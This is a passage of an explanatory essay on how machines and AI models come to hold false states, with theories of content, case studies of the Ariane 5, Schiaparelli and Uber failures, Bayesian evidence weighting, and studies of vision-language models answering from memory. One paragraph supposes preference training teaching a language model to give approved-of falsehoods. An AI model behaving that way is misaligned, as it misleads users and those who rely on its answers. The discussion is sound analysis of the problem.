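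Defenders of functional theories have replied in incompatible ways. The philosopher Nicholas Shea asks which property of the target caused the behaviour to persist. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this test to a frog that snaps at small black things. The snapping persisted because those things were flies, or because they were food, but not because they were black, since their colour did not feed the frog. On this view, a frog that snaps at an inedible pellet is mistaken. But if the pellet were minced meat, "food" would be true of it and "fly" would be false, and it is not obvious from Shea's test which of the two the frog represents.

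Karen Neander took the opposite side. She argued that a visual system that responds to small, dark, moving things is doing what it is for, and that its state should have a content that is true when the system works properly. On this view, the frog is right about the pellet. This ties error closely to malfunction and leaves the top right cell of the table almost empty, since a sound visual system in ordinary light would rarely be wrong. That is a serious drawback in a theory meant to explain how sound systems make mistakes.

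One could also accept every candidate at once and say that the dragonfly's state represents a small, black, nutritious, unpoisoned mosquito. Artiga objects that no scientist attributes such contents. He is less worried by Fodor's suggestion that the content might be "fly or pellet". He argues that there were no pellets in the evolutionary past, so the same reasoning would allow "fly or flying pig", and that ruling out such artificial categories is a problem for all of philosophy.

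Someone checking a machine often doesn't need to choose between the remaining candidates for what its state means, because if all of them are false, the state is false whichever is right. With a pigeon on the sensor at noon, the lamp's state is false whether it means "the street is dark" or "it is night". The choice matters only in a case like the eclipse, when the street is dark but it is not night.

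### Ariane 5 Flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 was destroyed on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, although none of the parts involved had broken. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board described the failure in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996). The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that worked out the rocket's orientation and velocity. The main computer steered the rocket using data from the active unit, while the other unit ran as a backup.

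1. Both units were still running a routine for aligning their sensors before lift-off, which served no purpose in flight. It calculated a value, the horizontal bias, that depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, the rocket from which the software came. The value grew too large for the 16-bit format into which the software had to convert it. The largest number such a format can hold is 32,767.
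3. The software had no protection against this, and the conversion failed. Following its specification, the unit reported a fault and shut down its processor. The backup stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later.
4. The active unit sent the main computer a diagnostic pattern of bits, which the main computer used as flight data. It swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct "an attitude deviation that had not occurred".
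5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow and broke up, 39 seconds after the start of the ignition sequence.

The false state was in the main computer. Swivelling the nozzles keeps a rocket on course only if the rocket has turned off course by a corresponding amount. By Papineau's rule, then, the numbers meant that the rocket had turned that far off course, but it had not. The same bits may have been entirely correct as diagnostic output from the unit that produced them. The main computer wrongly treated them as flight data, though it applied the right procedure for such data.

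It is harder to say whether anything malfunctioned. The Inquiry Board describes the shutdown as switching off two healthy units, and it notes that the supplier was only following the specification. The units worked as specified but failed to give the main computer the rocket's orientation. The case's row in the table therefore depends on which function one has in mind, but it stays in the column for false states.

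The alignment routine had been making a separate error since lift-off, also without any broken part. It assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known position, so in flight it treats the rocket's real movements as imperfections in the sensors.

The Board recommended that no sensor stop sending its best estimate. The European Space Agency accepted the recommendations, and ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) includes among its corrective measures that a unit should not shut down its processor when it detects a fault. This is the opposite of the remedy for machine B, where deleting an old reading was an improvement. A bedroom heater can wait for a new battery, but a rocket in flight has to keep steering. Even if the main computer had recognised the diagnostic pattern, it would have had no orientation to steer by, so a slightly false estimate would have been much better than none.

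On the earlier Ariane rockets, the routine allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence, but the engineers kept the routine so that the new rocket's software would match the old. The routine had no function on Ariane 5, although its code was practically the same.

### A coin detector in Panama

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a similar approach to ask where a machine's functions come from. His example is an American drinks machine that accepts quarters (25-cent coins). Inserting a quarter puts a part of the machine into a state he calls Q, and so does inserting some well-made metal slugs. Entering Q in response to a slug counts as a mistake because the people who designed and installed the machine wanted it to accept quarters.

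Somebody then ships the machine to Panama without changing anything inside it. From 1966 to 1984, American mints made Panama's quarter-balboa coins from the same stock as quarters, so the machine goes into the same physical state for either coin. In Panama, that state is the correct response to a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett, like Millikan, thinks that what the machine's response to its first quarter-balboa meant depends on why the machine is there. If the local drinks company chose it because it detects quarter-balboas, detecting them was already its function when the first coin dropped, and the response was correct. If the machine arrived by accident, its first response meant nothing, though the company might soon notice that it was useful and give it the new function. A counter inside the machine that still showed ten years of American coins would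 not settle the matter.

Fodor dismissed the case as irrelevant when Dennett put it to him, because he thought such a machine has only the meaning that people give it. The best-known source of this objection is John Searle, who compared a computer to someone following rules for shuffling Chinese characters without understanding any of them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes a related puzzle from Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, but every definition leads only to more unknown characters. Harnad concluded that the symbols in a traditional AI program have meaning only for the people who read them. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes a similar position on language models, arguing that even if a model follows the logical rules for "and",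 the word has no meaning when the model produces it.

Sloman replied that computers already use some symbols for themselves. A number in a program can refer to a location in memory because the computer reads or changes what is stored there, whether or not any person is watching. The summary that wrongly lists block 40 as occupied has this kind of meaning, because other programs will fail to get the block. The reply works best for things inside the computer, where the machine can reach what its symbols refer to. It is less convincing for a coin detector, whose only connection to Panama's currency is the weight and shape of the coins.

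Dennett accepted that the coin detector's meaning is borrowed but denied that people's meaning is fundamentally different. He imagined someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to carry and protect the sleeping capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own plans, but everything it does ultimately serves its builder's purpose. Dennett thought natural selection had built people in much the same way, to serve the survival of their genes. Searle and Fodor would reject the comparison because they hold that there is a fact about what a person means, and that this fact doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

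Who is right makes little difference to the question of error, though. A printed map has only borrowed meaning, but it can still show a bridge where there is none. If the drinks company's purposes make Q mean "quarter-balboa", then Q is false when a tourist inserts an American quarter. Borrowed meaning becomes a problem when nobody's purposes give the machine's state a meaning.

### Swampman

The philosopher Donald Davidson described the extreme case in 1987, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical copy of a human. The copy, called Swampman, talks and acts like the original but has no ancestors, has learned nothing, and has no designer. If functions come from history, none of his parts has a function.

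*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* (Lalor, 1998) illustrates what follows if function depends on history. A man has a blocked artery, and a copy of him appears at that moment, clutching its chest in the same way. The man's heart is failing because evolution favoured hearts that pump blood, so pumping is what it is supposed to do. The copy's "heart" has no such history, so there is nothing it is supposed to do and it cannot be failing. The copy's "beliefs" likewise have no content, because content requires a standard of correctness and a thing with no history has no such standard. Millikan and Neander add that the copy couldn't even acquire content by learning, because learning depends on basic abilities whose functions come from evolution.

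Others think the copy can acquire content. On Shea's theory, as Landau and Keren (2026) explain it in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but acquire it as he learns from feedback and some of his ways of acting become established. Lalor thinks much less is needed. If Swampman follows a buzzing fly with his eyes while trying to wave it away, his states are about the fly within moments. They would be about nothing if something moved him from planet to planet before he could finish a single glance.

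Sloman argued in 1994 that what matters is the part a state plays in the control system as it is now, and that no history is required. If lightning assembled a copy of machine C, with an estimate of 19.3 in a room at 18.5, the copy would turn the heater off too early, just as the original would, and a technician would look for the cause in the same place. But if one of the copy's valves were stuck, nothing about its present workings would show that the valve was *supposed* to open, so a machine without a history or a user could perhaps be mistaken but not broken.

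A defender of history can add that the copy tends to bring its *estimate* to 20, and brings the room to 20 only when the estimate is accurate. Its present workings may not show which of these is its goal, and if the goal concerns only the estimate, the copy makes no error about the room. Sloman's view therefore allows for error, but it seems to rule out fewer possible contents than a theory that can appeal to the past.

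Few real machines lack a history, as Swampman does. A downloaded copy of a trained neural network exists because the original did well in training, so the copy has a history even if it has never run. The question is then what that history makes the copy's states mean.

### Functions from training

Engineers choose a network's architecture and training task, but they don't choose what each internal state is for. Training adjusts connection strengths to reduce output errors. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) presents Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that this is a kind of selection and can give internal states functions. If a state has the function of representing X, activating it for Y is an error. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sums up their requirements as two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world through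 a suitable causal connection, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Neither condition requires cameras or limbs, so a network trained only on text could meet both.

The frog's problem also arises for neural networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what makes a state represent cats and not cat-shaped things. Suppose engineers train a network on photographs, some of which show cats but none of which show china cats. Training would reward a cat detector and a detector of cat-shaped things equally. The engineers then add photographs of china cats, labelled "no cat". Whenever the state leads the network to answer "cat" for one of these, training weakens the connections responsible. If the state still responds to a china cat afterwards, there is good reason to call that a mistake. Engineers can inspect a network's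 training data and retrain it in this way, whereas nobody can change the frog's evolutionary past.

Correlation alone doesn't show that a state has such a function. Landau and Keren make this point against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which proposes that large AI models increasingly resemble one another inside because they are all approximating the same reality. The evidence comes from comparing which inputs two models treat as similar. Landau and Keren object that agreement on this doesn't settle what either model represents, or when it would be wrong. They also cite a 2026 paper by Gröger and colleagues, which found that chance correlations multiply as models grow, and that many reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this. To establish content, Landau and Keren would have researchers identify the particular states that carry it, trace how later parts of the network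 use them, and show how they contribute to success and failure at a task.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a more basic objection. Functional theories explain what a state means in a system whose consumers already make organised use of it, so they cannot explain how such a system came to have content. Before a network is trained, for example, its later layers have random connections and make no organised use of what the earlier layers produce, and training shapes both together. This is a gap in an account of where representation comes from, but it matters less to someone checking a finished network, whose later layers already depend on the earlier ones in definite ways.

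Williams shows that the kind of training also affects what counts as an error. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it, completing "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" would be false as an answer about Poland but still correct as a prediction of what people write. Williams takes prediction to be the task of a model that has had no further training, because this first stage rewards only prediction. Such a model might still use internal states that represent real countries and capitals to make its predictions, and those states could be false even when the prediction is correct.

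Many models go through a further stage of training, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network learns to predict their preferences. Those predictions guide the model's training. Williams argues that if people prefer honest and accurate answers, truth helps to explain why the model answers as it does, and giving true answers can become part of its task. But the training responds to truth only through people's judgments, so it would reinforce a falsehood they reliably preferred as readily as a truth. The model's function could then be to give answers that people approve of, and it would fully perform that function by giving a falsehood they approved of.

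## Finding where stored knowledge or inference has overridden the evidence

A machine with working parts and correct sensor readings can still end up in a false state. This happens when it combines the readings with something stored, such as a prediction, a rule or a fact from its training, that is wrong or has too much weight. To find such an error, an investigator compares the evidence that reached the machine with the resulting state. If the evidence was right and the state was false, the error lies in what the machine added to the evidence or in how it combined them.

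### Why perception needs stored knowledge

Suppose machine D, the robot that carries parcels, judges distances with a single camera. The height of a door in the picture depends on the door's real height divided by its distance. An office door 2 metres tall at a distance of 5 metres gives a ratio of 0.4, and so does a playhouse door 1 metre tall at 2.5 metres. If the playhouse door is an exact scale model, the two pictures match, and no analysis of the picture alone can show which door is in front of the robot. To estimate the distance, the robot has to assume something, for example that doors are 2 metres tall. This works almost every time in an office building, but in a nursery the robot runs into the playhouse door because it judges the door to be 5 metres away when it is only 2.5 metres away.

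A flat image fits many solid scenes, so a system has to add assumptions of its own to choose between them. Sloman treated perception as partly driven by knowledge in *The Mind as a Control System* for much the same reason. More sensors reduce the ambiguity but require further assumptions. A robot with two cameras can work out distance from the difference between their pictures, but only if it matches each point in one picture with the right point in the other. On a wall where every tile looks the same, it may match the wrong points.

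People make a similar error when they look at the back of a hollow mask. The face curves away from them, with the nose farthest away, but from a few metres most people see an ordinary face with the nose pointing towards them. The psychologist Richard Gregory attributed this to people's long experience of faces, nearly all of which bulge outwards. The shading doesn't show whether the face is hollow, because a hollow face lit from below looks much like a solid one lit from above. As the viewer comes closer, the views from the two eyes differ more, and eventually the mask looks hollow.

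Telling the viewer that the mask is hollow doesn't have this effect. The viewer then has a true belief about the mask but still sees it wrongly. Similarly, correct information in one part of a machine may never reach another, so an investigator has to ask which of the machine's states is false.

### How much weight the evidence should get

Whether stored knowledge should outweigh a reading depends on how reliable each of them is, and Bayes' rule gives the exact answer. A *prior* is the probability a system gives to a hypothesis before the current evidence arrives. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability once the evidence is in:

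P(obstacle | alarm) = P(alarm | obstacle) × P(obstacle) / P(alarm)

A hypothetical delivery vehicle has an obstacle detector. At any moment, the probability of an obstacle ahead is 0.001. The detector gives an alarm with probability 0.95 if there is an obstacle and 0.02 if there isn't. In 100,000 moments, about 100 will have an obstacle, producing 95 genuine alarms, and the other 99,900 will produce about 1,998 false ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are genuine, so the posterior probability of an obstacle after one alarm is 95/2,093, or about 0.045.

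Further alarms are easier to handle with odds. Each one multiplies the odds of an obstacle by 0.95/0.02 = 47.5, provided the alarms are independent.

| Independent alarms | Odds of an obstacle | Probability of an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.048 to 1 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 2.26 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 107 to 1 | 0.99 |

Suppose there really is an obstacle, and the vehicle's computer treats the road as clear until the probability of an obstacle passes one half. After the first alarm, its state is still "clear". That is false, but the detector worked and the arithmetic is correct, so there is nothing to repair. A computer that treated every alarm as a real obstacle would have been right this time, but wrong about 21 of every 22 alarms.

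A probability of 0.045 isn't false just because there is an obstacle, any more than one wet afternoon refutes a forecast of a 5% chance of rain. The number can only be tested over many alarms. But the vehicle has to brake or drive on, and the state it uses to choose is true or false on each occasion. That state depends on the threshold for braking as well as the evidence. If a collision is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the vehicle should brake whenever the probability of an obstacle is above about 0.01. It should then brake at the first alarm, and by Papineau's rule the state that causes the braking means that there is an obstacle, which is true here. With a threshold above 0.045, the same alarm and the same posterior would lead to a false state.

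It matters a great deal whether the alarms are independent. If a shadow on the road sets off the detector, it will probably set it off again a tenth of a second later, and the second alarm adds almost nothing to the first. The correct probability stays near 0.045. A computer that treats the two alarms as independent will raise its estimate to 0.69 and stop for a shadow. The computer gives each alarm the right weight on its own, but its stored assumption that the alarms are independent causes the error.

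Enough evidence can overcome a very small prior, but none can change a prior of exactly 0. If the prior for an obstacle were one in a trillion, eight independent alarms would make an obstacle more likely than not. If it were 0, no number of alarms would change it, since 0 multiplied by 47.5 is still 0. The statistician Dennis Lindley named his advice against such priors Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Programmers usually create a zero prior by leaving a possibility off a list, and seldom by writing the number 0.

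### The same calculation for a temperature

Machine C, the heating controller that predicts, can weigh its evidence in the same way. Its formula moves the prediction towards the reading by a fraction g, which the earlier examples set at 0.2. The Kalman filter, a method published by Rudolf Kalman in 1960 and widely used in navigation systems, calculates g from two variances. A variance here is the average squared error, so a variance of 4 corresponds to a typical error of 2 degrees.

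g = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

Suppose machine C predicts 20 °C with a variance of 0.25, and its sensor reads 26 °C with a variance of 4. Then g = 0.25/4.25, or about 0.059. The new estimate is 20 + 0.059 × 6, or about 20.35 °C, and its variance falls to about 0.24.

If the sun is shining on the sensor and the room is really at 20.3 °C, the estimate is excellent. If somebody has lit a stove and the room is really at 26 °C, the estimate is more than 5.6 degrees too low, although its variance corresponds to a typical error of only about half a degree. If every later reading is also 26 and the filter allows for no change in the room between readings, the estimate takes 16 readings in all to reach 23, which is about halfway. That is more than an hour at one reading every five minutes. Engineers usually prevent this delay by adding a little variance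 to the prediction at each step, to allow for stoves and open windows, so that g doesn't keep shrinking.

The filter does the same thing in the sunny room and the room with the stove. Nobody can tell from a single case whether its weights are wrong, because that depends on how often the sun shines on the sensor and how often somebody lights the stove. But its estimate is false in the room with the stove, however well the engineer chose the weights.

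### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars in October 2016, although its radar altimeter "functioned correctly", according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016). An independent inquiry found that the error began in another instrument. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* summarises the inquiry's findings, and other accounts describe how the error spread.

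1. About three minutes after the lander entered the atmosphere, its parachute opened and it began to rotate faster than anyone had expected. The unit that measured its rotation went past the top of its range. An ESA statement that Lakdawalla (2016) quotes puts the duration at about one second.
2. The guidance computer used these measurements to estimate which way the lander was facing. By the account in Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks*, the computer's estimate had the lander nearly upside-down, and it kept this estimate after the lander had steadied.
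3. The radar measured distance along a slanting beam. To get the height, the software used the estimated orientation to work out the vertical part of that distance, as Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* explains.
4. The result was an altitude below ground level. The lander released its parachute early, fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30 and switched on the equipment meant for use after landing. It was about 3.7 kilometres up, and it hit the ground at an estimated 540 kilometres an hour.

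A good radar reading could produce an impossible altitude because the software uses its estimate of the lander's orientation to convert distance to height. It multiplies the length of the beam by the cosine of the beam's estimated angle from the vertical. In round figures, a beam pointing straight down from 3,700 metres gives a height of 3,700 × cos 0° = 3,700 metres. If the computer estimates that the beam is 150 degrees from the vertical, the same reading gives 3,700 × cos 150°, or about −3,200 metres. Any estimated angle of more than 90 degrees makes the height negative, however accurate the radar reading is.

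This error differs from the one machine C made in the room with the stove. The computer used the radar readings, and no prediction outweighed them, but it interpreted them using a second estimate that was false. An investigator who looked only for evidence the machine had ignored would have missed the error.

Schiaparelli would have benefited from more stored knowledge. A lander that was high above the ground moments ago, and is still falling, cannot be below the ground, and this is one of the few hypotheses that can safely be given a prior of 0. Spaceflight101 notes that the software did not check whether its altitude was plausible. According to BBC News' *Schiaparelli*, the investigators believed that the lander could still have come down safely with other checks. Rejecting the impossible altitude would not have been enough. As with Ariane 5's missing orientation, the computer would still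 have needed another estimate to steer by, perhaps one based on the time since the parachute opened.

### The Uber test car

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. There was no pedestrian crossing at that point. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out second by second what the software registered. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system reported no sensor failure during the trip.

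The software predicted where an object would go from its *tracking history*, the series of places where the sensors had already detected it, and from a typical goal for objects of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, it usually predicted travel along that lane. But whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the history from before the change. Objects of the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

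| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | changes several times between vehicle and other | changes between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
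| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking across the road, but until 1.2 seconds before the impact, every path the software predicted for her falsely had her standing still or travelling along the next lane. The sensors had detected her successive positions, which would have shown that she was crossing. But each time the software changed her class, it stopped using her earlier positions and relied on what it had stored about vehicles, bicycles and unknown objects.

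The car sometimes predicted the wrong path even when its classification was reasonable. "Bicycle" was a reasonable label for someone pushing one, but the path predicted with that label was false at 2.5 seconds and became true only at 1.2 seconds. An investigator who checks only whether the car classified her correctly will miss the predicted path, which mattered most for braking.

News reports at the time attributed the crash to a possibility missing from the system's design. Fortune (2019) quoted investigators' documents, which said the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The passage that Streetsblog (2019) quoted makes the stronger claim that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. This would make the crash a case of a zero prior.

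The NTSB's final report is more qualified. The software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians who were away from a crossing, but it could still predict that they would cross, based on their observed speed and direction, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as one. The software could therefore predict such a crossing, but only from a history of movement, which it discarded each time an object's class changed. Uber later changed the software to keep that history.

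Even 2.6 seconds before impact, a correct prediction would have left the car enough room to stop. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact, travelling at 20 metres a second, and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the software's own braking limits. By 1.2 seconds before impact, when the predicted path first matched Herzberg's, only about 20 metres were left. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it worried that the car would react violently to false alarms.

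The false predictions were only part of the explanation. The NTSB said the probable cause was that the operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to watch the road and take over, was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

### Models that count from memory

Experimenters can find out how much a neural network relies on a picture, and how much on what it learned in training, by making the two conflict. Engineers can't simply read this off the network, as they can with the weights in a filter or the rules in a driving program.

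Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on images that contradicted what the models had learned. They changed one detail of familiar things, such as giving birds a third leg and mammals a fifth, adding a stripe to the Adidas logo or removing a piece from a chessboard. They then asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question correctly on the unaltered pictures. On the altered pictures, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and only 2.12% on the animals. One of the seven kinds of task raised the average because it used yes/no questions about optical illusions, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. Without that task, the average is about 11%.

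Of all the models' answers to the altered pictures, 75.7% were the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge, such as four legs for a puma. Removing the background reduced this share to 35.12% and raised accuracy to 38.14%, so whatever makes a thing easy to recognise also seems to help trigger the usual answer. Adding the subject's name to the picture lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, barely helped. Giving them examples of animals with extra legs did not help, and some replies included doubts about whether the examples were valid.

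A prior can also come from the picture itself. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of marks in every cell but one followed a pattern. The models could not have memorised these new grids, but 56.02% of their wrong answers gave the number that would have continued the pattern.

Vo and colleagues tested whether the evidence had reached the models by training a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, the parts of such models that turn a picture into numbers. The classifier got the leg counts right 95.26% of the time, so the numbers evidently still contained information about the extra leg, and the models' answers went wrong somewhere after that. However, the classifier was specially trained to extract this information, which may be in a form that the rest of the model never learned to use.

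Vo and colleagues found similar errors in GPT-5 and Grok-4. The best evidence for models of 2026 comes from *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026), which tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, which suggests that the altered pictures were not hard to see. Some pictures in the earlier test may have been hard to see, since people working under a time limit scored anywhere from about 45% to 96% on it.

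When the models answered wrongly about the altered pictures, they gave the usual count 77% of the time if the question offered four possible answers, and about 74% of the time if they had to supply the number themselves. Ordinary miscounting would have spread the errors more widely. The models also gave the usual count far more often when a part was missing (64–67% of answers) than when there was an extra one (22–36%).

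The two tests use different pictures and different kinds of question, so the rise from 17.05% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress. Sonnet 5 had the best score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in the main test. When they switched it on for four smaller open models, accuracy on the altered pictures rose by only 3.8 points. They did not try this with GPT-5.6 Luna or Sonnet 5, so the results don't establish how well either model does at its best.

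A misunderstanding of the question can account for only a small part of the errors. "How many legs does this animal have?" can be a question about pumas in general, and four is then the right answer. In that case the model's state would be true of one target, the species, while the questioner had another in mind, the puma in the picture. Alzahrani and colleagues tested something close to this by adding an instruction to count "only what you actually see" and a warning that some images had been altered. This leaves no doubt about the target, but it raised accuracy by just 4.3 points, to 53.8%.

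Alzahrani and colleagues also measured *attention* in some of the models, the numbers that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of the computation. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, gave 35.2% more attention to the parts of the picture it had to count when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Increasing attention to those parts, without adding anything to the picture, raised accuracy by 3.3 points across 14 models. This is direct evidence, which the classifier alone could not provide, that the models were underusing information they already had. But the gain came from using the best of 12 settings for each model, and it leaves most of the errors unexplained.

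A model that answers from prior knowledge may not revise its answer even when given a closer look at the relevant part of a picture. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) starts from this premise and describes a test that keeps the picture and question the same but adds aids such as boxes, crops and enlarged details.

### When a document wrongly wins

Making a model rely more on the evidence does not always help, because the evidence may be wrong. Many language models receive documents along with a question so that they can use facts newer than their training. If Poland had moved its capital to Kraków, a recent article could correct the model's stored answer of "Warsaw". But if the article was a hoax, the model would do better to keep its stored answer.

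Suppose a model's stored answers on one subject are right 90% of the time and the documents are right 80% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that when both are wrong they give different answers. The stored answer is right and the document wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases. The reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, and both are wrong in 2%. When the two disagree, the stored answer is therefore right 18 times out of 28, or 64% of the time. On a subject where facts change quickly, the stored answers may be right only half the time. By the same calculation, the document is then right in 67% of disagreements. A model that always trusts documents, or never does, will be wrong more often than necessary on one of these subjects.

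For *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou collected more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, each with a passage containing the answer, and then altered those answers by small or large amounts. Six leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, abandoned their own correct answer for the passage's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was further from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. Both tendencies are in the direction Bayes' rule implies, but the models deferred to the passages far too much for a test in which so many passages were wrong. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the rate may well have changed.

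If a model gives a false answer after being given a document, an investigator can ask the same question without the document. A correct answer then suggests that the document caused the error, while the same false answer suggests that the model had already stored it, either from ordinary training or because somebody deliberately implanted it. Whether an answer counts as false also depends on the question. If a leaflet states the wrong dosage, a model that repeats it when asked for a summary has described the leaflet correctly, but the same dosage would be a false answer to a question about how much of the drug to take.

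### What an inferred state can mean

Schiaparelli's computer registered an altitude below ground level, but no lander had ever caused that state by being underground. A second of off-the-scale rotation and a correct radar reading caused it. If a state meant whatever caused it, this one would mean something about rotation and radar, and it would be true. This is the disjunction problem again, but inference makes the result harder to accept because part of the cause is inside the machine. Machine C's estimate of 20.35 °C came partly from a reading of 26 and partly from its own prediction of 20, so on the crude causal theory the estimate would partly mean that machine C had predicted 20.

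Suppose a second controller in the same room also predicts 20 and receives a reading of 26, but gives its prediction a variance of 4 instead of 0.25. Its g is 0.5, so its estimate is 23 °C. We would ordinarily say that the two controllers disagree about the room's temperature, and a good thermometer could show which estimate is closer. If each estimate meant only what had caused it, the controllers would not disagree, and both would be right.

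The filter's arithmetic supports the ordinary view. The variance of 4 describes how far the sensor's readings tend to be from the room's temperature. As a record of the sensor's output, the reading of 26 has no error, so its variance should be 0. Then g would be 0.25/0.25 = 1, and the estimate would be 26. Averaging a prediction and a reading makes sense only if both are estimates of the same thing.

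This argument depends on an engineer having chosen the variances with the room in mind. No engineer chose the corresponding weights in a vision-language model, so the same conclusion about that model would need evidence that training adjusted the weights in response to errors about what was in the pictures. The argument rules out the proposal that machine C's estimate means nothing more than its own causes, but it does not settle exactly what the estimate is about, which might be the whole room or only the air around the sensor.

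Schiaparelli's negative altitude must therefore get its meaning from something other than what produced it. Part of that meaning seems to come from the scale it belongs to. The computer had registered other heights on the way down, and differences between its numbers corresponded to differences in height. So a number below zero on that scale stands for a position under the ground, even if no lander has ever been there.

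## Reading what a state says from its structure

A map gets its meaning much as Schiaparelli's scale of heights does. The lines on machine D's map connect its rooms in the same pattern as doors connect the rooms of the building, though nothing about any single line makes it a door. A *structural representation* is a state whose parts are related to each other in a way that matches the relations among the things it represents. Most collections of things don't have the matching pattern, so the structure limits what the state can be about. This limit could give a machine's state a definite content, and so make it possible for the state to be false, even when its causal links to the world are loose.

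### Axioms and their models

In *What Enables a Machine to Understand?*, Sloman (1985) asked how a machine could refer to things it can never fully inspect. Referring to its own memory is easy, but referring to other people's minds or the inside of the sun is harder. Sloman's answer starts from geometry, where axioms can partly define words that have no explicit definition. A *model* of the axioms is any collection of things that makes them all true.

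Here are three axioms about points and lines:

1. Any two points lie together on exactly one line.
2. Every line has at least two points on it.
3. No line has all the points on it.

These axioms leave "point" and "line" undefined, and the words could stand for unexpected things. Suppose three people form a separate club for each pair. If the people are the points and the clubs are the lines, all three axioms are true. Now add a fourth axiom: given a line and a point not on it, exactly one line through that point shares no point with the first line. The three people and their clubs don't satisfy this axiom, because any two of the clubs share a member. Four people with a club for each pair satisfy all four axioms, and so does the ordinary plane of school geometry. The fourth axiom rules out one model but leaves others, and it doesn't define "point" or "line".

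The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the name *meaning postulates* for sentences that a language adopts to restrict what its words can mean. They can rule out most of a word's possible meanings. For a logician, a relation among four things is just a set of ordered pairs. Four things make 16 ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible relations. Suppose the word "joined" comes with two postulates, that nothing is joined to itself and that if one thing is joined to another, the second is joined to the first. Then only the six unordered pairs of different things matter, and 2⁶ = 64 relations remain.

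Sloman thought that people rely on such restrictions too. Someone blind from birth can attach much the same meanings to colour words as a sighted person, because those words have rich connections with words that both share, such as "surface", "edge" and "stripe".

Sloman then extended the idea from sentences to machines. A vision program may contain no axioms, only data structures and procedures for changing them. But if the machine also uses those structures to guide its actions and predict the results, only some environments will fit them. Machine D might use its map to predict that driving through the kitchen's left-hand door leads to a room with one other exit. In most buildings, that prediction would fail when D tried it. Acting in the world and perceiving the results restricts the possible environments, as axioms restrict their possible models. He accepted that more than one may remain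 in both cases.

Sloman also gave causal links a role. He denied that a machine needs a direct link to everything it refers to, since people refer to the remote past and to things that may never exist. But he thought that referring to a *particular* physical thing, such as the Tower of London, requires some causal link. That link may run through other people's reports, so even a machine with only a text terminal could have one. A thinker with no causal links could have only general thoughts, such as that somewhere there is a building with four rooms in a ring. Causal links reduce the ambiguity, Sloman wrote, "though they never totally remove it".

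### A ring of four rooms

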